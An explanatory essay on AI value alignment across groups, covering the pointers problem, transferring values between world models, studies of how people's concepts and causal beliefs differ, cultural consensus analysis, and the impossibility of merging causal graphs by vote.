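# Can one human world model serve as the target when an AI takes on the values of many people?

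## Values stated in different world models, and four possible targets

A world model is a person's or an AI's representation of what exists, what causes what, and how likely things are. People state their values in terms of their own world models. Someone who wants a warm house, a fair wage or a contented grandmother wants these things as their own model represents them. Other people's models differ, sometimes in detail and sometimes in which things they contain. An AI that acts for many people therefore has to translate values from one model to another. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, have mostly addressed this problem for one person and one AI. With a group, it is no longer obvious what the AI should translate from, or whether any single model could stand in for everyone's.

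### World models and their parts

Home thermostats are a small, well-studied example. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed people in Michigan about how they heated their houses and inferred two theories from their answers. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room at the set temperature. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting only makes it run longer. In the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, and a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. Heating engineers accept the feedback theory. Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held the valve theory, and he suggested that it may work perfectly well for them day to day.

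A structural causal model expresses a theory like this in a form one can calculate with. It consists of variables, each with a source of random noise and an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, use the example of a test score that depends on hours of study, motivation and some randomness. Because the equations run only from causes to effect, one can use the model to predict what an action would do. To find the effect of setting a variable by hand, one replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. This intervention is usually written do(X = x).

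For the thermostat, write S for the dial setting, T for the room temperature and H for the heat that the furnace gives out per minute. Both theories have an equation by which T rises with H and falls as heat leaks out of the house. They part over H:

- feedback: H = h if T is below S, and 0 otherwise
- valve: H = c × S

where h and c are constants. Now somebody comes home to a house at 60°F, wants it at 68, and thinks of turning the dial to 85. Under the feedback equation the furnace gives out h at either setting until the room reaches 68, so the house gets there no sooner, and then it overshoots. Under the valve equation the furnace gives out 85/68, or 1.25 times, as much heat, and the house warms faster. Two householders who want exactly the same thing will predict different effects from do(S = 85), and so they will do different things.

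The ontology of a world model is the set of variables and kinds of thing it contains. These two householders have nearly the same ontology (a dial, a furnace, heat, temperature) but differ in one equation. Other people have different ontologies, and the trouble then usually concerns latent variables, which a person infers but never directly observes. Another person's happiness, for example, is a latent variable that we might infer from a smile.

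### The pointers problem

People care mostly about latent variables in their world models, which is the starting point of *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020). The paper models an idealised person who has a causal model over variables X and a utility function u, and who picks the action a with the highest expected utility, E[u(X) | do(A = a)]. The inputs to u are things like trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever the light that hits the eye. This person also cares about the actual values of those variables. For example, they want their friends to be happy, not just to appear happy. They can even care about the happiness of a stranger whom they will never meet or think of, and whose happiness they will therefore never estimate.

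An AI built to help this person needs to find whatever corresponds to those inputs in its own model or in the world. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem and asks which functions of which variables, if any, in the environment or in another world model correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means.

Asking the person to rank options does not solve this problem. Suppose the AI has them rank pictures of possible worlds, and they miss a genocide in a country that the pictures barely cover. They will rank that world as if nothing were wrong. If a few pictures do show mass graves in news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low, the AI may only learn to prefer genocides that stay out of the news. The person could rank the AI's actions instead, but only if they can foresee the effects and their world model can represent the actions. A premodern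 thinker's model, for example, could not have represented genetic engineering.

Watching the person's choices also can't show whether they care about hidden things or only about their visible signs. Let u′(o, a) be the average of u over the latent variables, given observations o and action a. Averaging u′ over the observations gives the same expected utility as u for every action, so someone who maximises u′ behaves exactly like someone who maximises u.

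If the AI uses the person's model, it inherits the person's false predictions. If it uses its own, the inputs to u may have no meaning, as in Wentworth's example of somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, gives a more ordinary example. A model of five correlated variables can link every pair, which takes ten links, or posit a single hidden variable behind all five. The hidden variable makes thinking easier, and people readily posit one. They talk about depression this way, although many psychologists believe it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Having invented the variable for convenience, people come to care about it and want depression gone. An AI that tracked all the linked phenomena but had no variable for depression would then be trying to remove something absent from its model. Persuading everyone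 that depression was cured would clearly be the wrong solution.

Language models have made some of this look easier than it did in 2020. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that neural networks seem to contain a lot of structure that people can recognise, including apparent counterparts of human concepts. An AI trained on human writing probably has a variable close to most people's concept of "tree". But its designers would still have to identify that variable and make the AI act on it. The AI's fluency also doesn't supply a match for ghosts. A shared word is weaker evidence of a shared concept than it looks, because even two humans often mean different things by "love" or "democracy", as Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept Alignment*.

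### Value transfer, for one person and for many

Value transfer means restating values defined in one world model so that they can guide choices made in another. The simplest formula for it comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which considers a single artificial agent that replaces its own model with a better one. The agent might start with a classical physics model and the goal of keeping a region of space at some temperature, which depends on how atoms move. It then adopts a quantum model that may contain no atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

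Let O₀ be the possible states of the world according to the old ontology, and let U : O₀ → ℝ be a utility function that gives each of those states a number. Let O₁ be the states according to the new ontology. Given a map φ : O₁ → O₀, which matches each new state with the old state it amounts to,

(U∘φ)(s) = U(φ(s))

is a utility function on the new states. The map runs from new to old, which can look backwards. It has to, since the agent will be choosing among states described in the new way and needs to know what each of them would have counted as before. For a person and an AI, O₀ belongs to the person and O₁ to the AI.

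φ need not give a single answer. De Blanc lets it assign each new state a probability distribution over old states, in which case the transferred utility is the average of U under that distribution. In de Blanc's worked example an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares, has the goal of standing at the right-hand end, and discovers that there are five squares. A computer search for a good φ matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle ones. The transferred goal comes out as 1 for the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope. Had the goal been the second square from the left, the same φ would have given 1 for the second of the five squares and 0.503 for the third. The agent would then treat the middle of the corridor as half of what it was after, which is defensible, though hardly something it valued before.

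With a group there are many U's. Person i has a utility function Uᵢ on an ontology Oᵢ, and the formula calls for a φ into each one. "The human world model" would have to name some single ontology that could replace all of these, and nothing guarantees that there is one. Even the plain average of the group's values, (U₁ + … + Uₙ)/n, has no meaning as it stands. One can only add functions that take the same inputs, and U₁ takes states of O₁ while U₂ takes states of O₂. (How to compare the strength of different people's wants is a further problem, and it arises even when everyone's ontology is the same.)

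How much people's ontologies differ is partly an empirical question, and there is decent reason to think they overlap a lot. Wentworth and Lorell observe that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must do nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear the word. Rane and colleagues also think that humans start with much in common in how they conceive of the world, but they collect cases where people's concepts differ. A young child who watches someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short wide glass and a tall thin one will believe the tall glass holds more, because the child lacks the adult concept of volume. The child and an adult may therefore struggle to agree on a fair division of juice. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist both use the word "motion", but they use it to explain quite different things.

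Agreement about what will happen also doesn't prove that two people share one model. Wentworth and Lorell start with two agents who make identical predictions about what they will observe but may explain it with different latent variables. D'Acunto and Battiloro go further and assume, as a premise of their mathematics rather than a finding about people, that every causal model is imperfect and subjective. In their framework, it therefore makes no sense to ask for the one true causal description of a system.

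### Three kinds of disagreement

People's models and values can come apart over which variables exist, over what causes what, and over what matters.

A dispute over a highway in New Zealand involved a disagreement about what exists. In 2002 the Ngāti Naho, a hapū (a Māori kin group) in the Waikato region, objected to the highway because it would destroy the lair of Karutahi, one of their taniwha, powerful beings that live in swamps, rivers and other waters in Māori tradition. For the Ngāti Naho, Karutahi was something a road could harm. The engineers' model presumably had no such variable. The two sides settled anyway. According to *Taniwha today*, a page in the government's encyclopedia, Te Ara, the road agency agreed to reroute part of the highway, while an NZ Herald report from when work was about to restart describes a 30-metre rock fill next to the swamp. In either version, the agency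 could protect the place without believing in the taniwha.

The two thermostat theories disagree about causes, but they use the same variables and differ in only one equation. Real cases tend to be messier. The stretch of road near the swamp had a long record of head-on crashes that were often hard to explain. Corbett, also writing in the New Zealand Herald, reported that Māori had long blamed the taniwha for the deaths, while the road agency and the travelling public expected modern engineering to deal with them. This is also a dispute about causes, but the Māori explanation requires a variable, the taniwha, that the other side's model lacks.

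People can share a world model and still disagree over what matters. In Kempton's interviews, the clearest exponent of the valve theory, a man Kempton calls Bill, believed that turning the dial up high would warm the house faster. But he also felt that doing so was "sinful", a feeling he attributed to something Calvinist or Puritan in himself. He thought he ought to set the dial where he would eventually want it and bear the cold in the meantime. Someone who held the same theory without this scruple would turn the dial up high.

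Yet when Bill obeys his scruple, he handles the dial as a feedback theorist would. An AI that saw only the dial readings would get both his model and his values wrong. Researchers face the same difficulty. Kempton had two years of hourly settings from 26 New Jersey townhouses, and in one of them somebody adjusted the thermostat at least hourly whenever anyone seemed to be awake. He attributed this to the valve theory, but he had not been able to interview the residents, and he conceded that a quarrel over the right temperature could leave a similar record. Aragon, James and Gauthier (2022), in *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, followed the radiator settings in 47 flats for a year and classed 49% of households as behaving like people with the feedback theory. Some of those households may well be like Bill, behaving this way without holding the theory.

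The kinds of disagreement also need different remedies. If someone showed Bill how the furnace works, he would give up his theory and no longer feel the temptation. The same demonstration would not reconcile two people who both understand the furnace but disagree about whether comfort is worth the fuel.

### Four targets

Four candidates could fill the place that the person's own model has in de Blanc's formula. With any of them, the AI can still make predictions with its own model. The choice changes the terms in which the AI receives people's values.

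A merged model is computed by a fixed rule that combines several people's variables, causal links and probabilities into one ontology with one set of equations. The rule might keep every variable that anyone has and accept a causal link whenever a majority accepts it. The designers then restate each person's values in the merged ontology, and a single φ connects that ontology to the AI's. Nobody has to change their mind, though the merged model may not be one that anybody holds. Several theorems address which rules of this kind are possible.

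Per-person translation uses no shared human model. Each person keeps their own Oᵢ, and the AI has a separate map φᵢ from its own ontology into each Oᵢ. The transferred values Uᵢ∘φᵢ are all functions of the AI's states, so one can add them, trade them off or bargain over them. For a shared house, the AI would have one map for Bill and another for a housemate who holds the feedback theory.

A deliberated model is one that people come to accept by exchanging evidence and reasons. Bill and the housemate might time how long the house takes to warm up at two settings and discuss the result. Like a merged model, a deliberated model has one ontology and one φ, but no formula produces it, and its authority comes from people accepting it. The deliberation can be real or hypothetical. Coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal for what an AI should aim at, uses hypothetical deliberation. Demski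 summarizes it as what people would think if they were somewhat smarter and better informed and had grown up together for longer.

The last candidate is the AI's own world model, used for everyone. People's values are then functions Vᵢ on the AI's states, so the formula needs no φ. Designers could elicit these values by describing outcomes in the AI's terms and asking people to rate them. Under per-person translation, each person's Uᵢ, defined on their own Oᵢ, is the standard for whether a translation is faithful, but here no human model serves as that standard. Demski proposes an intermediate option, in which AIs would use whichever models people believe track the things they care about, much as someone might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of depression over their own.

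### Five tests

A target has to exist for real populations, including any that contain both road engineers and Ngāti Naho. It is easy, but not enough, to describe a model that serves a group whose members all list the same variables or would all be persuaded by the same evidence.

The target model must also be free of contradiction. In a standard structural causal model, the arrows from cause to effect cannot form a loop. One person may think that bad sleep causes low mood, and another that low mood causes bad sleep. Each view is consistent on its own, but a model that includes both arrows has a loop, and the ordinary method for computing the effect of an intervention no longer works. The requirement also rules out probabilities that don't add up to one and preferences that form a cycle.

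The target should keep whatever everyone agrees on. If everyone thinks that insulation slows heat loss, that link belongs in the model. If everyone prefers one option to another, judged by their own beliefs and values, the group should prefer it too, which is the Pareto principle. This second requirement is more contentious. Bill and his housemate may both vote to set the dial at 68 and leave it there, he because he thinks a higher setting would be extravagant and she because she thinks it would be pointless. If she came to believe the valve theory, they might well stop agreeing. In the extreme case, called spurious unanimity, people agree on an option only because their differences in belief and in value cancel out, and it is not clear how much weight such agreement deserves.

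The target must not reduce to one person's view. The result may match what somebody already thought, but the procedure fails if it would return that person's model whatever the others believed. This can be tested by asking whether the result would change if the others changed their minds. Whoever writes the merging rule, chairs the discussion or trains the AI could impose their own view in a similar way.

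Finally, there has to be a rule for unmatched variables, which someone values but which have no counterpart in the model the AI translates into. Demski extends Wentworth's ghost example to people whose whole morality, including honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives, is justified by keeping the ghosts of their ancestors happy. Then they learn that there are no ghosts. They might keep the rules anyway, drop everything the ghosts had justified and be left with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, or work out which of their old values they would have come to hold without the ghosts. Beforehand, they may not trust themselves to choose well among these options. To pass, a target needs some provision for such people, even if it is only a provision for asking them. Demski would rather see a translation fail gracefully than settle for the best available match when no match is good. De Blanc's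 formula doesn't fail gracefully on its own, because φ has to map every state of the AI's model to an old state or a mixture of old states. U∘φ therefore returns a value for the ancestors' happiness whether or not anything in the AI's model is relevant to it.

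## Testing whether a group of people shares one world model

If the members of a group share one world model, that model can be the target, and nobody has to merge, negotiate or translate between different models. Whether they share one is an empirical question. People with the same model should sort and describe things in similar ways and agree about what would happen if somebody intervened. Some differences would remain, because people guess, make mistakes and know different amounts. A fair test has to measure this noise and check whether people differ by more than it can explain. Psychologists have mostly run such tests on the meanings of words. Anthropologists have a method that works on beliefs, including beliefs about causes.

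### How many concepts of a penguin?

For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States online. Half of them judged ten animals and half judged ten American politicians. Each participant saw one target, such as "finch", with 36 pairs of other items from the same list, and chose the item in each pair that was more similar to the target. Participants answered every question twice and also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer.

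People gave the same answer the second time in 88% of cases, so they weren't answering at random. Agreement between different people averaged 50%. (The paper gives 33% for the lowest concept, which can't be a plain rate of agreement: when everybody picks one of two options, random pairs agree about half the time or more. The cluster counts don't depend on this figure.)

To count the concepts people held for each word, the researchers grouped the people who had judged it into clusters. Members of a cluster have the same probability of answering a given question one way or the other. The statistical model is weighted toward few clusters and adds one only when it explains the answers well enough to justify the added complexity. It also accounts for how often people contradicted themselves, so noise alone should not produce extra clusters. With about 100 people per word, the researchers found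 5 to 13 clusters per animal and 9 to 19 per politician.

A larger sample would presumably turn up more. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species in a forest, and Marti and colleagues borrowed one of their estimators. In its basic form it is

estimated total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

where S is the number of clusters observed, n the number of people, f₁ the number of clusters with one member and f₂ the number with two. Many clusters with a single member suggest that more remain unseen. If 90 people fell into eight clusters, four with one member and two with two, the estimate would be about 12. A refined version of this formula put the totals for the real words between roughly 5 and 50. The paper's headline is that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns, which is a little strong for the most widely shared animals.

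How people are spread across the clusters matters more than the number of clusters, since ten clusters would hardly matter if nearly everyone belonged to the same one. The chance that two random people belong to the same cluster ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, Celeste Kidd, the senior researcher, put the chance at around 12% for "penguin".

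Participants mostly didn't notice this. They expected about two thirds of people to agree with them whether the true figure was near zero or near 80%, and their guesses rose only on the questions with the highest agreement.

A second experiment asked about features instead of similarity. Another 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about animals or politicians, such as whether a finch is smart. The questions covered 105 features for each category. The number of clusters was similar to that in the first experiment, with 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful.

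### What the clusters might be

Two people may know the same facts about seals but disagree about whether a seal is more like a penguin or a whale, because one is thinking about cold water and the other about mammals. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, tested whether people generally favour one kind of comparison. Their questions set shared biological class against shared habitat and other associations, and some people relied on class much more than others did. People who favoured class for animals also tended to favour category for manufactured things, for example by matching a train with a motorcycle rather than a platform. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.33, with 80 people). At least part of the apparent variation in people's concepts of a penguin is therefore probably a difference in how they make comparisons.

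In a third experiment, one person gave three cue words for a hidden word and another person tried to guess it. Guesses were somewhat more accurate when the two had similar habits, although the effect only just reached statistical significance.

Differences in word meaning can also matter a great deal even when people agree about the world. A US survey asks people whether they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. Duan and Lupyan cite follow-up research in which 54% of respondents counted a cigarette after a single puff, while 23% counted only those they had finished. Two people with the same smoking history and beliefs about tobacco could therefore give opposite answers. An AI that collects values by questionnaire would run into this problem constantly, but better questions would solve it without a second world model.

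Language background adds to the variation. *Conceptual Diversity Across Languages and Cultures* compared how strongly native English speakers and native Chinese speakers proficient in English judged other words to go with 42 English nouns. The groups showed some difference on all 42 nouns, and the evidence was strong for nearly 95% of them. The researchers then looked for clusters of people with similar answers. Nearly 69% of the nouns had more than one cluster, and in nearly 64% of those, or about 44% of all the nouns, the clusters were related to native language. For the other nouns with several clusters, native language did not account for the differences between people, so a separate model for each language community would miss them. Some of the difference between the language groups may also come from the labels, because an English noun may poorly match the concept a Chinese speaker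 normally uses.

Newer work tries to separate real differences between concepts from uncertainty about borderline cases. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) had 253 people adjust cartoon faces one feature at a time, each person passing the face on to the next, until the faces looked as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people then rated 1,028 of these faces for six emotions. People disagreed more about whether the ambiguous faces showed a positive or a negative emotion. But their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the faces made to look happy than for the ambiguous ones. Happiness is one of the latent variables that people care about most, and apparently people infer different amounts of it even from a clear smile. Some of this variation could come from how people use the top end of a slider, though the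 researchers adjusted for each person's use of the scale.

In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) asked 125 people to define concepts in their own words. Software turned each definition into a vector, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Some people's definitions were consistently further from everyone else's, which suggests that part of the variation comes from differences between people, not just between words. To check that the vectors captured something about concepts, the researchers used them to predict each person's judgements about what a concept covers. The predictions were right 63% of the time, against 50% by chance and a ceiling of 89% set by people's consistency. The vectors therefore carry some information about a person's concepts but miss a lot.

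### What people share all the same

If people's concepts were as private as some of these numbers suggest, ordinary conversation ought to fail far more often than it does. People don't confuse penguins with albatrosses, as Scientific American remarked in its article on the penguin study. Susan Gelman, a psychologist who took no part in the study, told the magazine that something is shared, even if what people attach to it is more idiosyncratic than researchers had thought. Children's quick learning of words would also be hard to explain if they and their parents carved up the world in unrelated ways. (Wentworth and Lorell's proposed explanation is natural latents, latent variables that different observers can each recover from different parts of the same data.)

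People may also be better at anticipating differences than Marti and colleagues found. In *Shades of confusion*, Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) showed 485 people words, from concrete ones like "lemon" to abstract ones like "fairness". Participants picked the colour they most associated with each word from a set of 88 and said how strongly they expected others to share the association. They accurately judged which associations were common and which were their own. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Marti and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.45 between expected and actual agreement. People can perhaps tell that they are more likely to disagree about "fairness" than about "lemon", while having little idea which of their judgements about a single word are unusual.

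In a second experiment, Murthy and colleagues had pairs of people communicate concepts using only colour chips. The pairs did badly at first on words with variable associations, then improved quickly as each settled on its own conventions. A lot of real conversation works this way. People don't need identical concepts beforehand if they can notice and fix misunderstandings, so successful communication is weaker evidence for one shared model than it looks. It does show that their models are similar enough for them to make these repairs.

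None of these experiments tests a causal model directly. People can differ over whether a seal is graceful and still agree about what would happen to seals if the fish disappeared. They can also agree on how to describe something but disagree about how it works, which is more dangerous for an AI. Kempton's householders could probably have agreed on what a thermostat looks like, where it hangs and what it is for, but they would still have made different predictions about turning the dial to 85. Finding such differences requires asking people about causes.

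### Cultural consensus analysis

*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a method for anthropologists who don't know the right answers to their own questions. An anthropologist who asks villagers which diseases are contagious wants to learn what the local culture holds, and some villagers will know this better than others. The method uses only the pattern of agreement among their answers to estimate both the culture's answers and how well each person knows them.

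It rests on assumptions that real data can violate:

- There is one answer key, the same for everyone in the sample.
- People answer independently, so that they agree only because each of them knows some of the key, or by luck.
- Each person has a fixed competence D, the probability of knowing the answer to any question. The questions are therefore equally hard.

The calculation goes as follows.

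1. Ask everyone the same questions, each with L possible answers. For every pair of people i and j, work out M, the share of questions on which their answers match.
2. Correct for luck. If people guess at random when they don't know, i and j match with probability DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L. Rearranging gives DᵢDⱼ = (LM − 1)/(L − 1).
3. Solve for the competences. N people give N(N − 1)/2 such equations with only N unknowns, so one looks for the values of D that fit all of them best.
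4. Reconstruct the key by letting people vote on each question, with more weight for those with higher competence.

Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students, who answered 40 true-false general knowledge questions. Two of the students matched on 34 questions, so M was 0.85 and the corrected figure 0.70. In a calculation with just four students, the method gave these two competences of 0.90 and 0.76, whose product, 0.68, is close to the corrected figure. The method recovered 37 of the 40 answers from those four students, even though two of them did rather badly on the quiz. With all 41 students it recovered 39, missing only a question about the surname of the star of *Spartacus*, which most students got wrong. When most people share a mistake, the method returns the mistake, so it works for describing a group's world model but is a bad way to find out what is true.

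### Passing and failing the eigenvalue test

Checking whether one answer key exists is the step relevant to a single human world model. The corrected matches go in a table with a row and a column for each person. If there is one key, each entry is roughly the product of the two people's competences, and a single factor explains the whole table. Factor analysis gives each factor an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the pattern it accounts for. The first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and everyone should have a positive score on the first factor. In the quiz, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about five. Many researchers treat a ratio above three as a pass, but *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes another way to judge the fit.

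The scores must also be positive, because a good ratio alone doesn't show that a group agrees. Suppose half of a group answers true wherever the other half answers false. Corrected matches are then 1 within each half and −1 between the halves. One factor explains this table perfectly, so the ratio is as good as it could be, even though the two halves disagree about everything. Only the negative scores reveal this disagreement. If the halves instead had unrelated answer keys, the table would have two equally large eigenvalues, and the ratio would reveal the split.

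Weller had asked 24 people in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 to sort 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and by whether they needed a cold medicine. The answers about contagion passed the test easily, but the answers about medicine failed. For contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, everyone's score was positive, and average competence was 0.82. All 24 people said that measles, whooping cough and smallpox were contagious and that arthritis was not.

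On hot and cold remedies, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores on the first. They split 13 to 10 on measles, though they had all agreed about its contagiousness. Romney and colleagues reran the analysis on the 12 people with positive scores, in case the town contained two cultures with different answer keys. The first two factors then accounted for 24% and 22%, so this smaller group showed no sign of a shared set of beliefs either.

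These are beliefs about causes, or close to it. A contagious disease spreads from one person to another, and people expect a remedy to have an effect. Largely the same group of townspeople therefore shared one part of a causal model of the same 27 diseases but not another. The result also matters for anyone who hopes to replace one human model with a few, one for each culture, because a group that fails the test may contain no shared model rather than two.

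The method needs few informants, which makes it attractive for this purpose. If average competence is 0.7, nine people are enough to settle at least 95% of true-false questions with 99% confidence. Personas played by one language model are a poor substitute for those people, because the method assumes that informants are independent and such personas are not. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gave panels of four simulated personas 310 moral scenarios for each of 20 countries, and every panel passed the test, with median eigenvalue ratios above 22. The paper used the test to check that the panels were coherent, which is reasonable, but the results would be very weak evidence about the people of those countries.

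### Asking about causal links

A consensus test can detect differences between people's world models only if its questions bring them out, so it should ask about interventions for which rival models predict different results. If a researcher asks whether turning up a thermostat warms a cold house, people with the feedback theory and people with the valve theory will both say yes, and the group will appear to share one model. To tell them apart, the researcher has to ask whether the house would reach 68 degrees sooner with the dial at 85 than at 68, which only the valve theory predicts.

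One could try to test a whole causal map in this way by listing some variables and asking, for every ordered pair, whether the first affects the second. Ten variables give 90 true-false questions. But most people will draw few of the possible arrows, so a group with nothing in common can pass the test. Suppose everyone picks ten of the 90 arrows at random. Two people will then agree on about 80% of the questions, almost always because neither drew the arrow, and the usual correction for guessing reduces this to 0.60. Every pair has about the same level of agreement, so the table has one dominant factor with positive scores. Romney and colleagues point out that measuring agreement by covariance avoids the problem of people leaning towards one answer. With random arrows, the covariance between two people would be about zero.

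Whoever writes the list of variables settles the ontology before anyone has answered, so a person whose model contains a taniwha can't put it on their map if the list leaves it out. Asking people for variables first helps only if the researcher keeps the unusual answers. Marti and colleagues took their features from 16 people and dropped any that came up only once. That is sensible for comparing ratings, but in a study of what people value, a variable that only one person mentions may be the one that matters.

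### Sharing by degree and by domain

"Do these people share a world model?" has no useful yes-or-no answer. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, a follow-up to the study with Buehler, gives a simple way to put sharing on a scale. For one concept, the distance between the responses of persons i and j is

δᵢⱼ = (1 − vᵢ·vⱼ)/2

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the vectors for their responses, scaled to length one. Sharedness is 1 minus the average distance over all pairs. The same distances can show whether a particular group, such as judges, differs from the wider population on a concept like punishment by more than members of that population differ from each other. This is still a measure of wording, and two people who disagree about which of two things causes the other could well produce similar vectors. For causal beliefs the consensus test is the better tool, and the size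 of the first factor can serve as a rough scale.

How much people share also depends on the kind of concept. Durstewitz and Buehler review evidence that people agree more about middle-level categories such as "apple" than about broad ones such as "fruit", and more about concrete concepts than about abstract ones. This is a problem for value transfer because people express many of the values they care about most in abstract words such as fairness, dignity and harm. High agreement about animals and furniture is weak evidence that people agree about these values.

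A careful tester would therefore state which group and which domain the results cover. An AI advising a clinic in Weller's town could use a single human model to decide which patients to isolate. But if it used a single model to choose remedies that patients would regard as right for their illness, it would be wrong about roughly half of the measles patients.

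## Merging several people's causal models into one

For a group with no shared world model, the next candidate is a merged model. Most people's models sum up years of experience that nobody recorded, so the merging rule has to work from the models alone. If people still had the data behind their models, it would be better to pool the data and learn a single model from it.

A causal model consists of a graph, which shows what affects what, and numbers, which give the strength of each effect. It makes sense to merge the graphs first and then the numbers, though both steps have problems.

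### Voting on arrows

In *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) imagine an aid agency that asks three experts about the risk of famine in a region. The experts use the same four variables: rainfall (R), crop yield (Y), political conflict (P) and famine (F). Each expert draws arrows from causes to the variables they directly affect, and nobody's arrows form a loop.

The simplest rule is a majority vote on each possible arrow, and it can work well. Suppose all three experts draw R → Y and Y → F. Expert 1 thinks conflict causes famine directly and adds P → F. Expert 2 thinks conflict causes famine only by disrupting farming and adds P → Y. Expert 3 thinks conflict disrupts both farming and food distribution and adds both arrows. P → F and P → Y get two votes each, so the majority graph matches Expert 3's.

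Now suppose the experts disagree in a different way. All three still draw R → Y, but their other arrows are these:

| Expert | Other arrows | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y → F, F → P | Poor harvests cause famine, which causes conflict |
| 2 | F → P, P → Y | Famine causes conflict, which causes poor harvests |
| 3 | P → Y, Y → F | Conflict causes poor harvests, which cause famine |

The arrows from crop yield to famine (Y → F), from famine to conflict (F → P) and from conflict to crop yield (P → Y) have two votes each, so the majority accepts them all. The merged graph then has a loop, although none of the three original graphs had one. As with bad sleep and low mood, the loop blocks the usual way of computing an intervention's effect, which is to work out each variable after its causes. That method gets no further than rainfall, because crop yield depends on conflict, conflict on famine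 and famine on crop yield.

Accepting every arrow that any expert draws produces the same loop. Requiring unanimity removes the loop but leaves only R → Y. In that graph, harvests and famine are unconnected, which none of the experts believes.

### The impossibility theorem

Bradley and colleagues show that this problem goes well beyond majority voting. They ask a merging rule to meet four conditions:

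- Universal domain: the rule accepts any combination of loop-free graphs.
- Acyclicity: the merged graph never contains a loop.
- Unbiasedness: whether the group accepts an arrow depends only on which people accept that arrow (independence). The rule also favours neither yes nor no, so if everyone reversed their answer about an arrow, the group's answer would reverse too (neutrality).
- Non-dictatorship: there is no fixed person whose graph is always the merged graph.

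Their Theorem 1 is that with three or more variables, no rule satisfies all four conditions.

Designers need universal domain if they can't know beforehand how people will disagree. They need acyclicity to compute the effects of interventions in the usual way. Non-dictatorship is a minimal requirement for keeping the target from reducing to one person's view. Unbiasedness is the condition most open to challenge. A majority vote in a group with an odd number of members is unbiased, but a unanimity rule is not. If two of three people accept an arrow, the unanimity rule rejects it. If all three then reverse their answers, only one accepts it, and the rule still rejects it.

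To see why the conditions clash, call a set of people a winning coalition for an arrow if the group accepts the arrow when exactly those people do. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, uses winning coalitions to sketch the proof of a closely related theorem, and a similar argument works here. The first step uses unbiasedness, which implies that if a set of people is not a winning coalition for an arrow, the people outside it form one.

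1. Take three arrows that would form a loop, and a winning coalition for each. Some person must belong to all three coalitions. Otherwise everyone could have a loop-free graph while the group accepted the loop.
2. A little more work of the same kind shows that the same coalitions win for every arrow.
3. The overlap of two winning coalitions also wins. If it didn't, everybody outside the overlap would form a winning coalition, and no person would belong to all three.
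4. Now take the smallest winning coalition and suppose it has two or more members. Pick one of them. Either that person wins alone or everybody else wins together, and in both cases the overlap with the original coalition is a smaller winning coalition. So the smallest one has a single member, and that person is a dictator.

With only two variables, majority voting on each arrow can't create a loop. A loop would need majorities for the arrows in both directions, and any two majorities share at least one person, whose own model would then contain the loop.

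The theorem is one of many results about judgement aggregation, the study of how groups can reach consistent judgements on connected questions. The oldest is Condorcet's eighteenth-century voting paradox. If one voter ranks x above y above z, another y above z above x, and a third z above x above y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. The famine example has the same structure, with "directly affects" in place of "is preferable to". Arrow's 1951 theorem generalises the paradox by showing that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship avoids such cycles while meeting a few other modest conditions.

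Majority voting can produce contradictions even without a cycle. List describes a court where one majority of judges finds that a defendant had a duty not to do something, another finds that he did it, and a third finds him not liable. According to List, such contradictions can arise whenever the questions include three or more statements that can't all be true together but are consistent if any one is left out. Three arrows in a loop are an example.

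### Ways around the theorem

The theorem allows rules that drop one of its conditions. Bradley and colleagues observe that dropping acyclicity would depart greatly from the usual understanding of causes. Dropping non-dictatorship is sometimes tolerable. For example, an agency could let one trusted expert draw the graph and still consult everyone about the probabilities. But letting one person draw the graph would defeat the purpose of a model that is supposed to represent many people's values.

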